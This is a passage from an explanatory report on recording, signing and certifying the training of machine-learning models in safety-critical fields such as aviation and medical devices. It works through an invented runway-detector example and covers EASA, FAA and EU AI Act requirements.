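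In one example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the arrows from the chart to the regional figures behind it and then to a government dataset. She also finds that one employee of a chart company produced both the regional figures and the chart.

An investigator could trace the runway detector in the same way. Suppose pilots report that it often misses a particular runway in the evening. The investigator starts with the file installed in the aircraft:

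1. The conversion step generated the installed file, using the frozen weights of run 7.
2. Run 7 generated those weights, using one version of the code, one container image, one settings file and the prepared training set.
3. The preprocessing script generated the prepared set from the labelled pictures in dataset version 3.2.
4. The labellers generated the labels for the evening pictures in March, using a written definition of "runway in view".
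5. The camera, identified by its serial number, generated the original pictures on four evening flights.

The investigator finds that the definition in step 4 is an early draft with an instruction to ignore runways partly in shadow. As a result, 310 training pictures of runways were labelled "no runway". The test pictures from that month have the same fault, so the test did not reveal it. The investigator can now follow the arrows in the other direction to find every other model trained on those labels.

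Each link needs matching hashes. If the weights that went into the conversion have a different hash from the weights run 7 produced, the trace ends there. The graph shows that the 310 pictures were used in training, but not that they caused the misses. Padovani and colleagues list the contribution of individual training examples as future work. For now, the investigator would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and compare the results.

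PROV can also link an activity to a *plan*, such as the training specification. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019), which extended PROV to machine learning, distinguishes prospective provenance (what should happen) from retrospective provenance (what did happen). With both in the same graph, a program can check, for instance, whether the learning rate fell after pass 20 as planned.

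Newer tools reduce the work of making these graphs. With yProv4ML, the engineer adds one command at the start of training and another at the end, and the library saves the installed packages and environment variables in PROV format. Further commands log the dataset, settings, metrics and files. Padovani and colleagues demonstrate it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and have also used it on more than 500 GPUs at once. Another tool, MLflow2PROV, builds a graph from existing MLflow and Git records.

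These tools record training much better than the work that comes before training. The labelling in step 4 happened months before run 7, so the training program could not have recorded it. The trace works only if the labelling software kept its own record, including the version of the definition used.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. Its main use is for searching. If someone finds corrupted labels in a public dataset, a manufacturer can search its bills of materials for every product that used that dataset. The two main formats for AI are SPDX and CycloneDX.

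SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how a working group considered 103 candidate fields and made only five mandatory for models and six for datasets, because it prioritized adoption over completeness. That was probably sensible for a general standard, but the result is loose for a training specification. The field for the training process, *informationAboutTraining*, accepts any text. The *hyperparameter* field takes a name and a value, so "momentum: 0.9" is a valid entry even though it does not specify which of the two versions of the momentum rule was used.

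CycloneDX is now also an international standard. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers machine learning models. The format can also describe how a component was produced. Both SPDX and CycloneDX have been weak at recording conversions. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 treated quantisation as a main element.

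In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these documents. It includes hashes of the model and datasets, and information on how people collected and labelled the data. A link to a model card can be enough to describe the training, and the list has no element for seeds or the stopping rule. The runway team could supply every element and still leave out much of what someone would need to repeat a run exactly. The working group wrote the list for cybersecurity, where the seed of run 7 hardly matters.

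### What a signature proves

Anyone who can replace the weights file may also be able to replace the hash in the record. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers the hashes of all of a model's files. If the check succeeds, the files came from the expected source and nobody has changed them since they were signed.

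Signing keys can leak, and employees can misuse them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a method that gives the signer a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or training job. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. A log stores the signature, so an insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name.

A signature doesn't show what happened to a model before signing. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has since March 2025 signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue, each just before publication. If someone swapped a model's weights after training but before signing, the signature would still be valid. Maruseac and colleagues leave details such as the training data and hardware to later versions of their format.

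Conversion creates another gap because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a signature on the original weights does not cover the quantised file that people actually run. Whoever converts the weights can sign the new file, but a dishonest converter can do this as easily as an honest one. Signatures also help only if someone checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking at download is still a manual step.

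Signing a record of each training step helps detect changes made to data between steps. The open framework in-toto lets the person or program responsible for a step sign a statement listing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the labelling step's output has the same hash as the preprocessing step's input, nobody changed the labels in between. A dishonest developer could still sign a false statement about what happened within a step.

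*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs the training instead of the developer. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and the settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto statement and a bill of materials. Hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per run, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

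Developers cannot run their own code on the platform. The prototype supports only approved workflows for classification and regression, so the runway team would probably need approval for its unusual loss function. Everyone also has to trust the platform, its signing key and its isolation. Other projects use processors with a protected area that can sign a statement about the program running inside it, but this ties the method to particular hardware. An outsider who trusts neither the platform nor these processors would have to repeat the training.

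An accurate record can still describe bad training. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data will pass their checks if its format is valid. The 310 mislabelled runway pictures would also pass, and the platform would sign the record of their use.

### Documents written for people

Someone still has to explain why the team collected the training data and where the model is likely to fail. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) lists several standard documents for this: FactSheets and Dataset Nutrition Labels from 2018, model cards from 2019 and Datasheets for Datasets from 2021. Datasheets are named after the documents that electronics manufacturers supply with each component. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, and which uses are unsuitable. A model card describes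 the model's intended uses, its test results and conditions, and its limitations. Hugging Face displays model cards on its model pages, and the CycloneDX bill-of-materials standard has a section for one.

Both documents describe a finished product, while a training logbook is a dated diary of the run, in which engineers note failures, restarts, manual changes and guesses about what went wrong. Meta published a well-known one in 2022 with its language model OPT-175B. In safety-critical work, a logbook is valuable because a manual change may depart from the specification. The entry for the power cut in run 7 should state who restarted the run, from which checkpoint, and why the team considered the result valid.

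Most evidence on how completely people fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face. Appel reports that Liang and colleagues found model cards for fewer than half of the models they studied. Developers filled in the training section relatively often, but fewer than 20% of cards covered risks and limitations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models. Their median length was about 238 words, which is too short for even the runway detector's specification.

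The gaps in model cards are mostly in the parts that require judgement. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted individual fields across a far bigger sample than those 100 cards. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and the bills of materials scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. The share that contained each kind of information was:

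| Information | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. The generator may have caused some of the low figures. It found no evaluation metrics for any of the models, which is hard to believe because over 90% of the cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* included them. The figures are therefore better evidence of what software can extract from public pages than of what developers wrote.

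A complete model card is also a poor guide to the model's quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a manual review of 500 models' cards, found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

Most of the models in Erfan and colleagues' study generate text, and public repositories in general show what developers document when no certifier requires records. Manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices have stronger reasons to keep full records, but they rarely publish them, so nobody knows how much more complete their records are.

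### A sample record

The record of run 7 could look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 7 of 10; 14 April 2026, 09:12 to 11:47 | Software |
| Specification | Version 2.0, with hash | Software |
| Code | Git identifier; no unsaved changes | Software |
| Data | Version 3.2; hash matches the specification | Software |
| Data suitability | Why these flights represent the operational design domain | A person |
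| Environment | Hash of the container image; graphics driver; processor model | Software |
| Seeds | 7 for the weights, 1,007 for shuffling, 2,007 for augmentation | Software |
| Settings | Batches of 100; learning rate 0.01, then 0.001 after pass 20; runway pictures count five times | Software |
| Reason for the loss weight | A weight of 2 missed too many runways; a weight of 10 gave too many false reports | A person, with results from the tracker |
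| Interruption | Stopped in pass 18; restarted from the full checkpoint at step 140 | Software |
| Cause and decision | Power cut; the engineer judged the run valid because the checkpoint held the complete state | A person |
| Stopping point | Stopped after pass 41; kept the weights from pass 36 | Software |
| Validation | 16 of 2,000 runways missed (0.8%); 62 false reports in 2,000 pictures (3.1%) | Software |
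| Selection | Lowest validation miss rate of the ten runs | Software |
| Test | 37 of 4,000 runways missed (0.9%) | Software |
| Known weakness | 11 of 400 runways missed in low sun, where the limit is 12; the team plans more evening flights | A person, with counts from software |
| Output | Hash of the weights file; signature | Software |
| Approval | Name, date and any departures from the specification | A person |

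Software can and should fill in most of the fields, because people make copying errors. It can record that the loss weight was 5 and confirm that the dataset is version 3.2. Someone still has to explain why the team rejected weights of 2 and 10, and argue that the flights in the dataset represent the conditions in which the detector will work.

Some tools now use language models to draft the written parts of these records. *AIGen* (2026) takes structured information from training tools and has a language model draft the rest. The drafts depend on what people have already written. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), removing the research paper from the source material left considerably more sections empty.

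Appel warns that automatic methods often introduce errors, but considers poor documentation better than none. That may be true of a hobbyist's model on a public website, but in the record of run 7, a false entry could be worse than a blank. The certifier would at least ask about a blank next to "reason for the loss weight", but might not question a plausible reason that no engineer had.

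## First view: specify and control the training process

People who want regulators to control the training process argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a learned model, so part of the confidence has to come from how the manufacturer made it. They therefore want manufacturers to keep records as full as that of run 7, even though this takes work and a certifier could test the finished detector without them.

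### Why test results are not enough

A test only samples a model's behaviour. Suppose the runway team describes its operational design domain with eight parameters, such as visibility, the height of the sun and the distance to the runway, and divides each into five ranges. That gives 390,625 (5⁸) combinations. The test set has 4,000 pictures, so it can cover at most about 1% of these combinations.

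EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the agency's 2024 concept paper, mentions this kind of counting as one way to check whether a dataset is complete. For testing, it sets the more modest aim of evaluating the model across all pairs of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations, and each combination would have 160 of the runway pictures on average. The team could manage that, but the tests might still miss a fault that appears only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the camera is vibrating.

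The meaning of a test result also depends on what happened before the test. Suppose two companies each report that their detector missed 37 of 4,000 runways. One company tested a single model once. The other failed three times, changed its training data after each failure, and retested on the same pictures until it passed. The second company's detector probably has a higher true miss rate, but nobody can detect the retesting by inspecting the finished model. This is the best argument for process control, because it should persuade even a certifier who trusts only tests.

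Control also helps when something goes wrong. A team that controls its process can correct the labels on the 310 mislabelled evening pictures of runways, retrain with everything else unchanged, and check whether the evening misses go away. Without that control, the old and new models would also differ in ways nobody recorded, so the team couldn't tell whether the correction had helped or whether the new model had acquired a different fault.

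### What EASA asks for

EASA calls its version of this approach *learning assurance*. An applicant takes planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements, handles new data and tolerates disturbances. Learning assurance extends development assurance, the method aviation already uses for conventional software.

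The requirements that applicants fix before training, under Objective LM-02, are one part of learning assurance. These are the other objectives that matter most for reproducing and explaining a model:

| Objective | What applicants should do | Example for the runway detector (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout its preparation | Count the pictures in each combination of conditions; rerun the preprocessing script |
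| LM-03 | State what credit they seek from the training environment, and qualify it accordingly | Qualify the script that counts misses |
| LM-05 | Document the result of training | Keep the curves and validation results of all ten runs |
| LM-07 | Balance bias and variance when choosing a model family; give evidence that training is reproducible | Retrain on ten resampled training sets |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Change some labels, pictures and seeds, and see how the misses change |
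| CM-01 | Apply configuration management to everything produced during development | Give each dataset a version; approve and log each change |
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developers, certification staff, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Developers need to know if the network relies on grass |
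| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | The map of 64 regional scores |
| EXP-09 | Record the operational data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Save the pictures and the detector's answers |

In LM-03, *credit* is a certification term for a check that an applicant wants to skip because it trusts a tool. Suppose the script that counts misses has a bug and reports 37 when the true number is 370. The team would install a dangerous detector that had passed its test. A team that relies on the script therefore has to qualify it, which means showing that it works properly. The team could instead have someone write a separate script, compare the two counts and claim no credit for either script. EASA applied similar reasoning in 2026 to AI-based tools in aviation companies. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently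 verifies its output.

This reasoning is harder to apply to the training software, because nobody can fully verify its output, a file of 24,417 weights. The reason for controlling the process was that tests miss things, which weakens the argument that the optimiser needs no qualification because tests would expose any bad detector its bugs produced. The concept paper gives no worked method for LM-03, so applicants and certifiers will have to settle this case by case.

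DM-07 has the most detailed guidance, which EASA divides into completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and the independence of the datasets. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. For representativeness, it advises applicants to set requirements for the choice of statistical method before choosing one, so that they don't pick whichever makes their data look best. The possible errors it lists include using one camera in development and another in service, taking all the data from a single source, and removing valid data mistaken for outliers.

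Under the traceability heading, applicants should show that every operation on the data is reproducible. The runway team can require an exact match for the script that shrinks the pictures, since rerunning it on the same files should give the same hash. Labelling is also an operation, but people don't repeat it exactly, so the best the team can do is have some pictures relabelled and report how often the labels agree.

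For LM-05, the training record should include curves for the loss and the error metrics. EASA also wants validation results in the metrics used for the safety assessment. This addition is sensible because a runway detector's loss can fall steadily while the detector still misses the runway in thirty consecutive images.

### What "reproducible" means in these objectives

Under EASA's guidance on complying with LM-07, applicants should choose a model family complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that variance becomes high, "in order to ensure reproducibility". Training is reproducible in this sense if a different sample of the same kind of data would have led to a model that performs about equally well. LM-07 therefore doesn't demand identical weights, though someone used to conventional software might read it that way.

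EASA suggests bootstrapping as one way to estimate variance. The runway team would draw 28,000 pictures at random from its 28,000 training pictures, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some pictures would turn up several times, and about 37% wouldn't turn up at all. (Pictures from one flight are so alike that the team would do better to draw whole flights.) The team would then train a detector on each of ten such sets. No two detectors would have the same weights, but if their validation miss rates ranged only from 0.7% to 1.0%, the variance would be low. A range of 0.6% to 3.1% would mean high variance, and the team would have to consider a smaller network or more data.

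This view connects reproducibility to explainability. EASA lets applicants accept somewhat more bias for a simpler model, as long as the model still meets its performance limits. Simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and they may also generalise better.

The guidance on the next objective, LM-08, is less convincing. Applicants measure bias as the average error on the training data and variance as the spread of that error. If a network is large enough to memorise its training pictures, it could miss no training runways in any of ten runs. Both figures would then be zero, even though the same ten networks might miss anything from 1% to 4% of runways in new pictures. A certifier should also insist on the validation figures from LM-07.

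LM-11 covers the effects of changing the training conditions. EASA lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors, and says applicants may also consider random starting weights, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning. Suppose the runway team reverses 2% of its runway labels and retrains. If validation misses rise from 16 to 19, the learning algorithm tolerates mistakes of that kind. If they rise to 60, the team needs much stricter checks on its labellers. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, so the team has to justify the limit it sets.

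The word "reproducibility" appears again in CM-01's list of configuration management principles, alongside versioning, change control and archiving, but EASA doesn't define it there. In conventional software, it usually means that a company can rebuild the same program from its archives. For a learned model, that would come close to bit-for-bit reproduction. Yet the guidance on CM-01 lists only the datasets and the tools that transform them as items to control. A company could archive all of these but lose its random seeds, and then be unable to repeat the training run. A certifier who wants identical weights should therefore ask for them explicitly.

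### Explanations and recordings

EASA treats explanation as dependent on a controlled process, and calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. For example, if nobody knows which labels the runway detector learned from, a map of its regional scores can show that it responded to the grass, but an engineer can't tell whether the labels or the network caused that response.

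Under EXP-02, the explanations should at least strengthen the link between the model's inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Supporting that claim is by far the hardest of the three, because explanations of individual outputs can miss a shortcut that the model uses only in rare conditions. EASA describes the methods it lists under EXP-03 as illustrative, because research on them is still developing and most apply to image networks.

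EXP-09 concerns recordings made in service, for which EASA distinguishes three uses. The operator uses them to monitor whether its crews are using the system safely. The manufacturer uses them to look for departures from expected behaviour, for example because conditions have drifted from those in the training data. Investigators use them to reconstruct what happened before an accident. Recording should start and stop automatically with the system, and the manufacturer should supply tools to convert the data into a human-readable form.

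The runway detector's recorder needs to store pictures as well as the detector's answers. With only the answers, an investigator might find forty seconds of "no runway" and be unable to tell whether a runway was there. At ten pictures a second without compression, the original colour pictures would take about 113 gigabytes an hour. The small grey versions that the network receives would take only 2.4 gigabytes, but they wouldn't reveal a fault in the step that shrinks them. The team could save all the small pictures and an occasional original.

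### From guidance to binding rules

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA does not call it definitive. The agency can still apply it to an individual aircraft project through a certification review item, a document that records how the project will handle a particular issue. Other regulators have drawn on EASA's framework. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* does so because the ordinary certification rules for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover learned components. The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead started with concrete applications and learned from each.

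EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

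EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, bases the work on the 2024 concept paper. Companies therefore have good reason to prepare for objectives like those in the table, though the wording may change. Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September, Ryan reported, EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN reported that it was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

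EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but lawmakers have to take them into account when they write rules for either. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements do apply directly to AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body.

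Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the manufacturer of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans has to prepare technical documentation before putting the program on the market, and keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV requires the manufacturer to describe the methods and steps of development, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise. The manufacturer also has to describe the training methods, the computing resources used, where the training data came from, and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible.

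Annex IV covers much of what a training specification and record would, but it is less strict than either. It has no entry for seeds, the order of the data or the versions of the software used in training, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show that training is reproducible. The manufacturer of the stroke program could describe its training honestly, satisfy Annex IV and still be unable to train the same model again.

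Article 12 of the Act, on record-keeping, covers logs that the system generates automatically while in use, not training logs. Manufacturers must keep the operating logs under their control for at least six months. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, which is short for equipment that may stay in service for thirty. The Act sets no retention period for the training data or the weights.

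According to a 2025 document from the Council of the EU, most of the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products. On either timetable, the stroke program's manufacturer still has time before the rules apply.

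Those supporting standards matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed their original 2025 deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and the two bodies adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Until they do, manufacturers have to interpret phrases such as "key design choices" for themselves.

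### Turning a training log into an argument

A certifier can receive every document on these lists and still not know how they show that the system is safe. Werner and colleagues criticise EASA for giving little guidance on how assumptions about the whole system should carry through to the neural network. The AMLAS method, from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, fills part of this gap by requiring developers to build a *safety case*, a structured argument in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence.

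AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. In the training stage, developers keep a model development log of their main decisions and the reasons for them. They then fill in a template for the argument. For the runway detector, the relevant part might run like this:

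1. The team claims that it developed the detector in a way that satisfies the safety requirements.
2. To support this, it claims that the detector meets the miss-rate limits on the developers' own test data, and that the development approach was suitable.
3. It supports the suitability claim with narrower claims about the type of model and its settings.
4. For the loss weight of five, the evidence is a log entry showing that a weight of two missed too many runways and a weight of ten gave too many false reports.

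The main benefit of this structure is that it makes the log easier to challenge. A reviewer who reads step 4 may notice that the team never tried weights between five and ten, or that it trained only one network at each weight, so the differences might be due to chance. The team then has to run more experiments or explain why they wouldn't matter. Reviewers might overlook the same entry in an ordinary logbook.

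AMLAS also separates the development team's test data from a verification set that the team does not see. The verification stage produces its own part of the argument, so good justifications in the training log can't make up for a failed verification.

The car industry has taken a similar route. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, supplements the standards on road vehicle safety. Under it, manufacturers develop AI components through a defined safety life cycle, manage datasets through a parallel one, and support the result with an assurance argument. The document also covers confidence in the software used for training, the problem EASA raises in LM-03. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than an international standard needs.

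Space engineers have guidance on machine learning but no requirements. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the standards for European space projects, issued a handbook in November 2024 on developing and verifying machine-learned functions. Because the handbook is only advisory, a spacecraft customer that wants a supplier to follow it has to write the relevant parts into the contract.

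### Approving the retraining in advance

US medical device regulation takes process control furthest. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. This rule suits machine learning models badly because manufacturers often want to retrain them as new data comes in. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their submission for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. The FDA published its final guidance on using these plans for AI in December 2024.

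In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and checking them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.

Suppose the stroke program works with scanners from two makers, A and B, and its manufacturer wants to add a third, C. The plan (with invented figures) might allow the manufacturer to retrain the same network with at least 3,000 scans from C, collected at five or more hospitals. It would then test the new version on scans withheld from the developers. To pass, the new version would have to find at least 90% of strokes on scans from C, and its detection rate on scans from A and B could not fall by more than one percentage point.

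If the new version finds 94% of strokes on scanner C but falls from 95% to 93% on scanner A, it fails, and the manufacturer has to keep the old version in service. Fixing the limits in advance helps because a manufacturer that wants to sell to hospitals with scanner C might otherwise persuade itself, after seeing the results, that a two-point drop was acceptable.

Because the FDA authorises this process without examining each resulting model, the plan has to be narrow. A protocol for adding a scanner, for example, doesn't permit the manufacturer to start using the model to detect tumours. If the manufacturer expects to retrain often, the plan also has to provide for new test scans, since reusing the old ones would make the results less and less reliable.

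The EU AI Act has a related provision for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer described it in the original documentation and it was part of the first assessment.

### Whether a good process makes a good model

A company can follow all these procedures and still produce a bad detector. The labellers who mislabelled 310 runway pictures were following their instructions. A careless company might also train an excellent detector by luck. Critics of process control argue that paperwork, however extensive, doesn't measure whether the detector detects the runway, which is what a pilot needs it to do.

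Nor can anyone yet convert process evidence into a failure rate. Objective LM-04 shows how far off that is. Under it, applicants should provide *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much a model's error rate on new data can differ from its error rate in training. EASA gives a well-known example:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the model family is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

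Suppose the runway detector's VC dimension equals its number of weights, 24,417. With 28,000 training pictures and δ at 5%, the bound is 0.85. The team could promise only that the error rate on new pictures lies within 85 percentage points of the training error, which is useless when the limit on misses is 1.5%. The team would need about 1.25 billion training pictures to reduce the bound to 1.5 points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. As an alternative, it mentions calculating a bound from a large test set, which relies on testing the product rather than on controlling its training.

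None of these bodies claims that a controlled process is enough. EASA wants applicants to test the trained model before and after converting it for the aircraft, and to monitor it in service. It sets separate objectives for reducing the risk that remains when the model can't be fully explained. AMLAS includes a verification stage, and an FDA plan includes performance limits that every update must meet. These bodies reply to critics that process evidence lets a certifier judge how far to trust the test results.

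That answer works better for some requirements than for others. To interpret 37 misses in 4,000, a certifier has to know whether the test pictures were independent of the training pictures, how many models the team tested, and which instructions the labellers used. The activation function and the shape of the loss curve matter much less once a frozen model has passed a sound test, though they may still help an engineer find the cause of a fault. A regulator that gives all these items equal weight will make applicants spend time on documents that hardly change anyone's confidence in the model.

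EASA's limits on learned components suggest that it sees process control as not enough on its own. For conventional software, a stricter assurance level mostly means more process, with more objectives and more independent checking. But EASA does not yet accept learned components at levels A and B, however much process the applicant offers. It says that there is little operational experience with its guidance, and that it cannot yet suggest a way to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

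## Second view: verify the finished model

When a pilot uses the runway detector, the aircraft carries 24,417 fixed weights and a program that multiplies and adds them. The labelling, the loss curves and the power cut in run 7 are in the past. People who want regulators to concentrate on the finished model argue that a certifier should judge it by what it does, regardless of how it was trained.

### Training as an unqualified tool

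*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) defines a frozen network by its architecture and the values of its weights and offsets. Such a network is an ordinary program that engineers can copy and run as often as they like. SAE International and EUROCAE write in their slides, "Once deployed, an ML model is software", and add that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

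A compiler bug could put a fault into an aircraft, but aviation companies still use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled program. On this view, the optimiser is a similar tool. If someone has fully checked the trained network, it doesn't matter whether the engineers chose the learning rate carefully or guessed it.

The argument depends on the word "fully", and engineers can get close to that for some small networks. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, described an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using Marabou, a program that searches mathematically for any input that would break a stated rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tested. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and is less than 2,750 metres away. It also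 found a case where the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A perfect training record would probably not have revealed that fault, and the proof about intruders flying in the same direction would hold even without the training records.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace deliberately chose a modest product when it took a learned component through the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its Recommended Cruise Level function, which is at level D, suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing.

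The FAA settles unusual certification questions in *issue papers*, which record how an applicant will show that a particular project meets the rules. According to Bezzecchi, Cofer and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and operational design domain and gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The white paper also listed the training datasets, tools and parameters, and explained how Collins collected and curated the data. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

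Collins had to describe its training to the FAA and show that the resulting network worked. But Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention a repeated training run or a limit on how much a retrained network could differ from the original.

This case suited the approach because the network replaces an existing algorithm. Engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for as many combinations of inputs as they want. The runway team has no such algorithm, so someone has to look at each picture and decide whether it shows a runway.

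### How the FAA and EASA differ

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. For learned AI, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate. These regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and include few rules about how to build it. The FAA accepts that its more detailed software guidance does not fit, since nobody can trace weights to requirements. Among other remedies, it suggests extensive stress testing of the component, then tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

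Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach bottom-up. The agency starts with less critical projects and expects general standards to follow. EASA works top-down and prefers to have its guidance ready before it approves the first applications.

The two also look for different evidence. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics on which applicants should set requirements for each system:

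- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Applicants then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. Most of this concerns the finished model, but the last characteristic concerns the data, and the first uses the data as the standard of correctness. A detector can therefore score well by repeating its labellers' mistake, as with the 310 mislabelled runways. Even a regulator that cares only about the product has to ask who labelled the test pictures, and how.

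EASA is closer to this position than its long list of process objectives suggests. It separates training from inference (running the trained model in service). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed inference model. If the runway team later moves the detector to a different processor, the old approval does not carry over automatically, so the team must work out which earlier checks to repeat.

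NASA researchers also asked for more than product evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a report written to inform the FAA. They want a model to show the required performance during development, after training, and after conversion into executable form. Their list of evidence also includes the choice of learning algorithm and the complexity of the model.

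### A draft standard for both regulators

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that both regulators could accept. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It applies only to models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, and a company can't use it if the safety assessment puts a function at level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors.

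Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes development processes rather than evaluation of the deployed model. EASA is mainly worried that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. That worry looks justified, since SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee has already missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE expects to publish the supporting information and the discussion of use cases only in June 2027, six months after the new target date for the standard, so the first applicants may have to manage without them.

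The draft divides the work into two parts. Engineers design, train and verify the model on their own computers, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and check the result. A *model description* links the two parts, giving an unambiguous account of the frozen model's computations that is detailed enough for someone to implement the model on other hardware.

For the runway detector, the description would contain the five layers, all 24,417 weights, the averaging step and the function that turns the final score into a probability. It would leave out the learning rate and the loss function, including the decision to count runway pictures five times. Those settings helped determine the weights but are not used to calculate the answer for a picture. An engineer can therefore build the aircraft version from the description without knowing anything about the training, but could not retrain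 the detector from it.

### How exact the copy has to be

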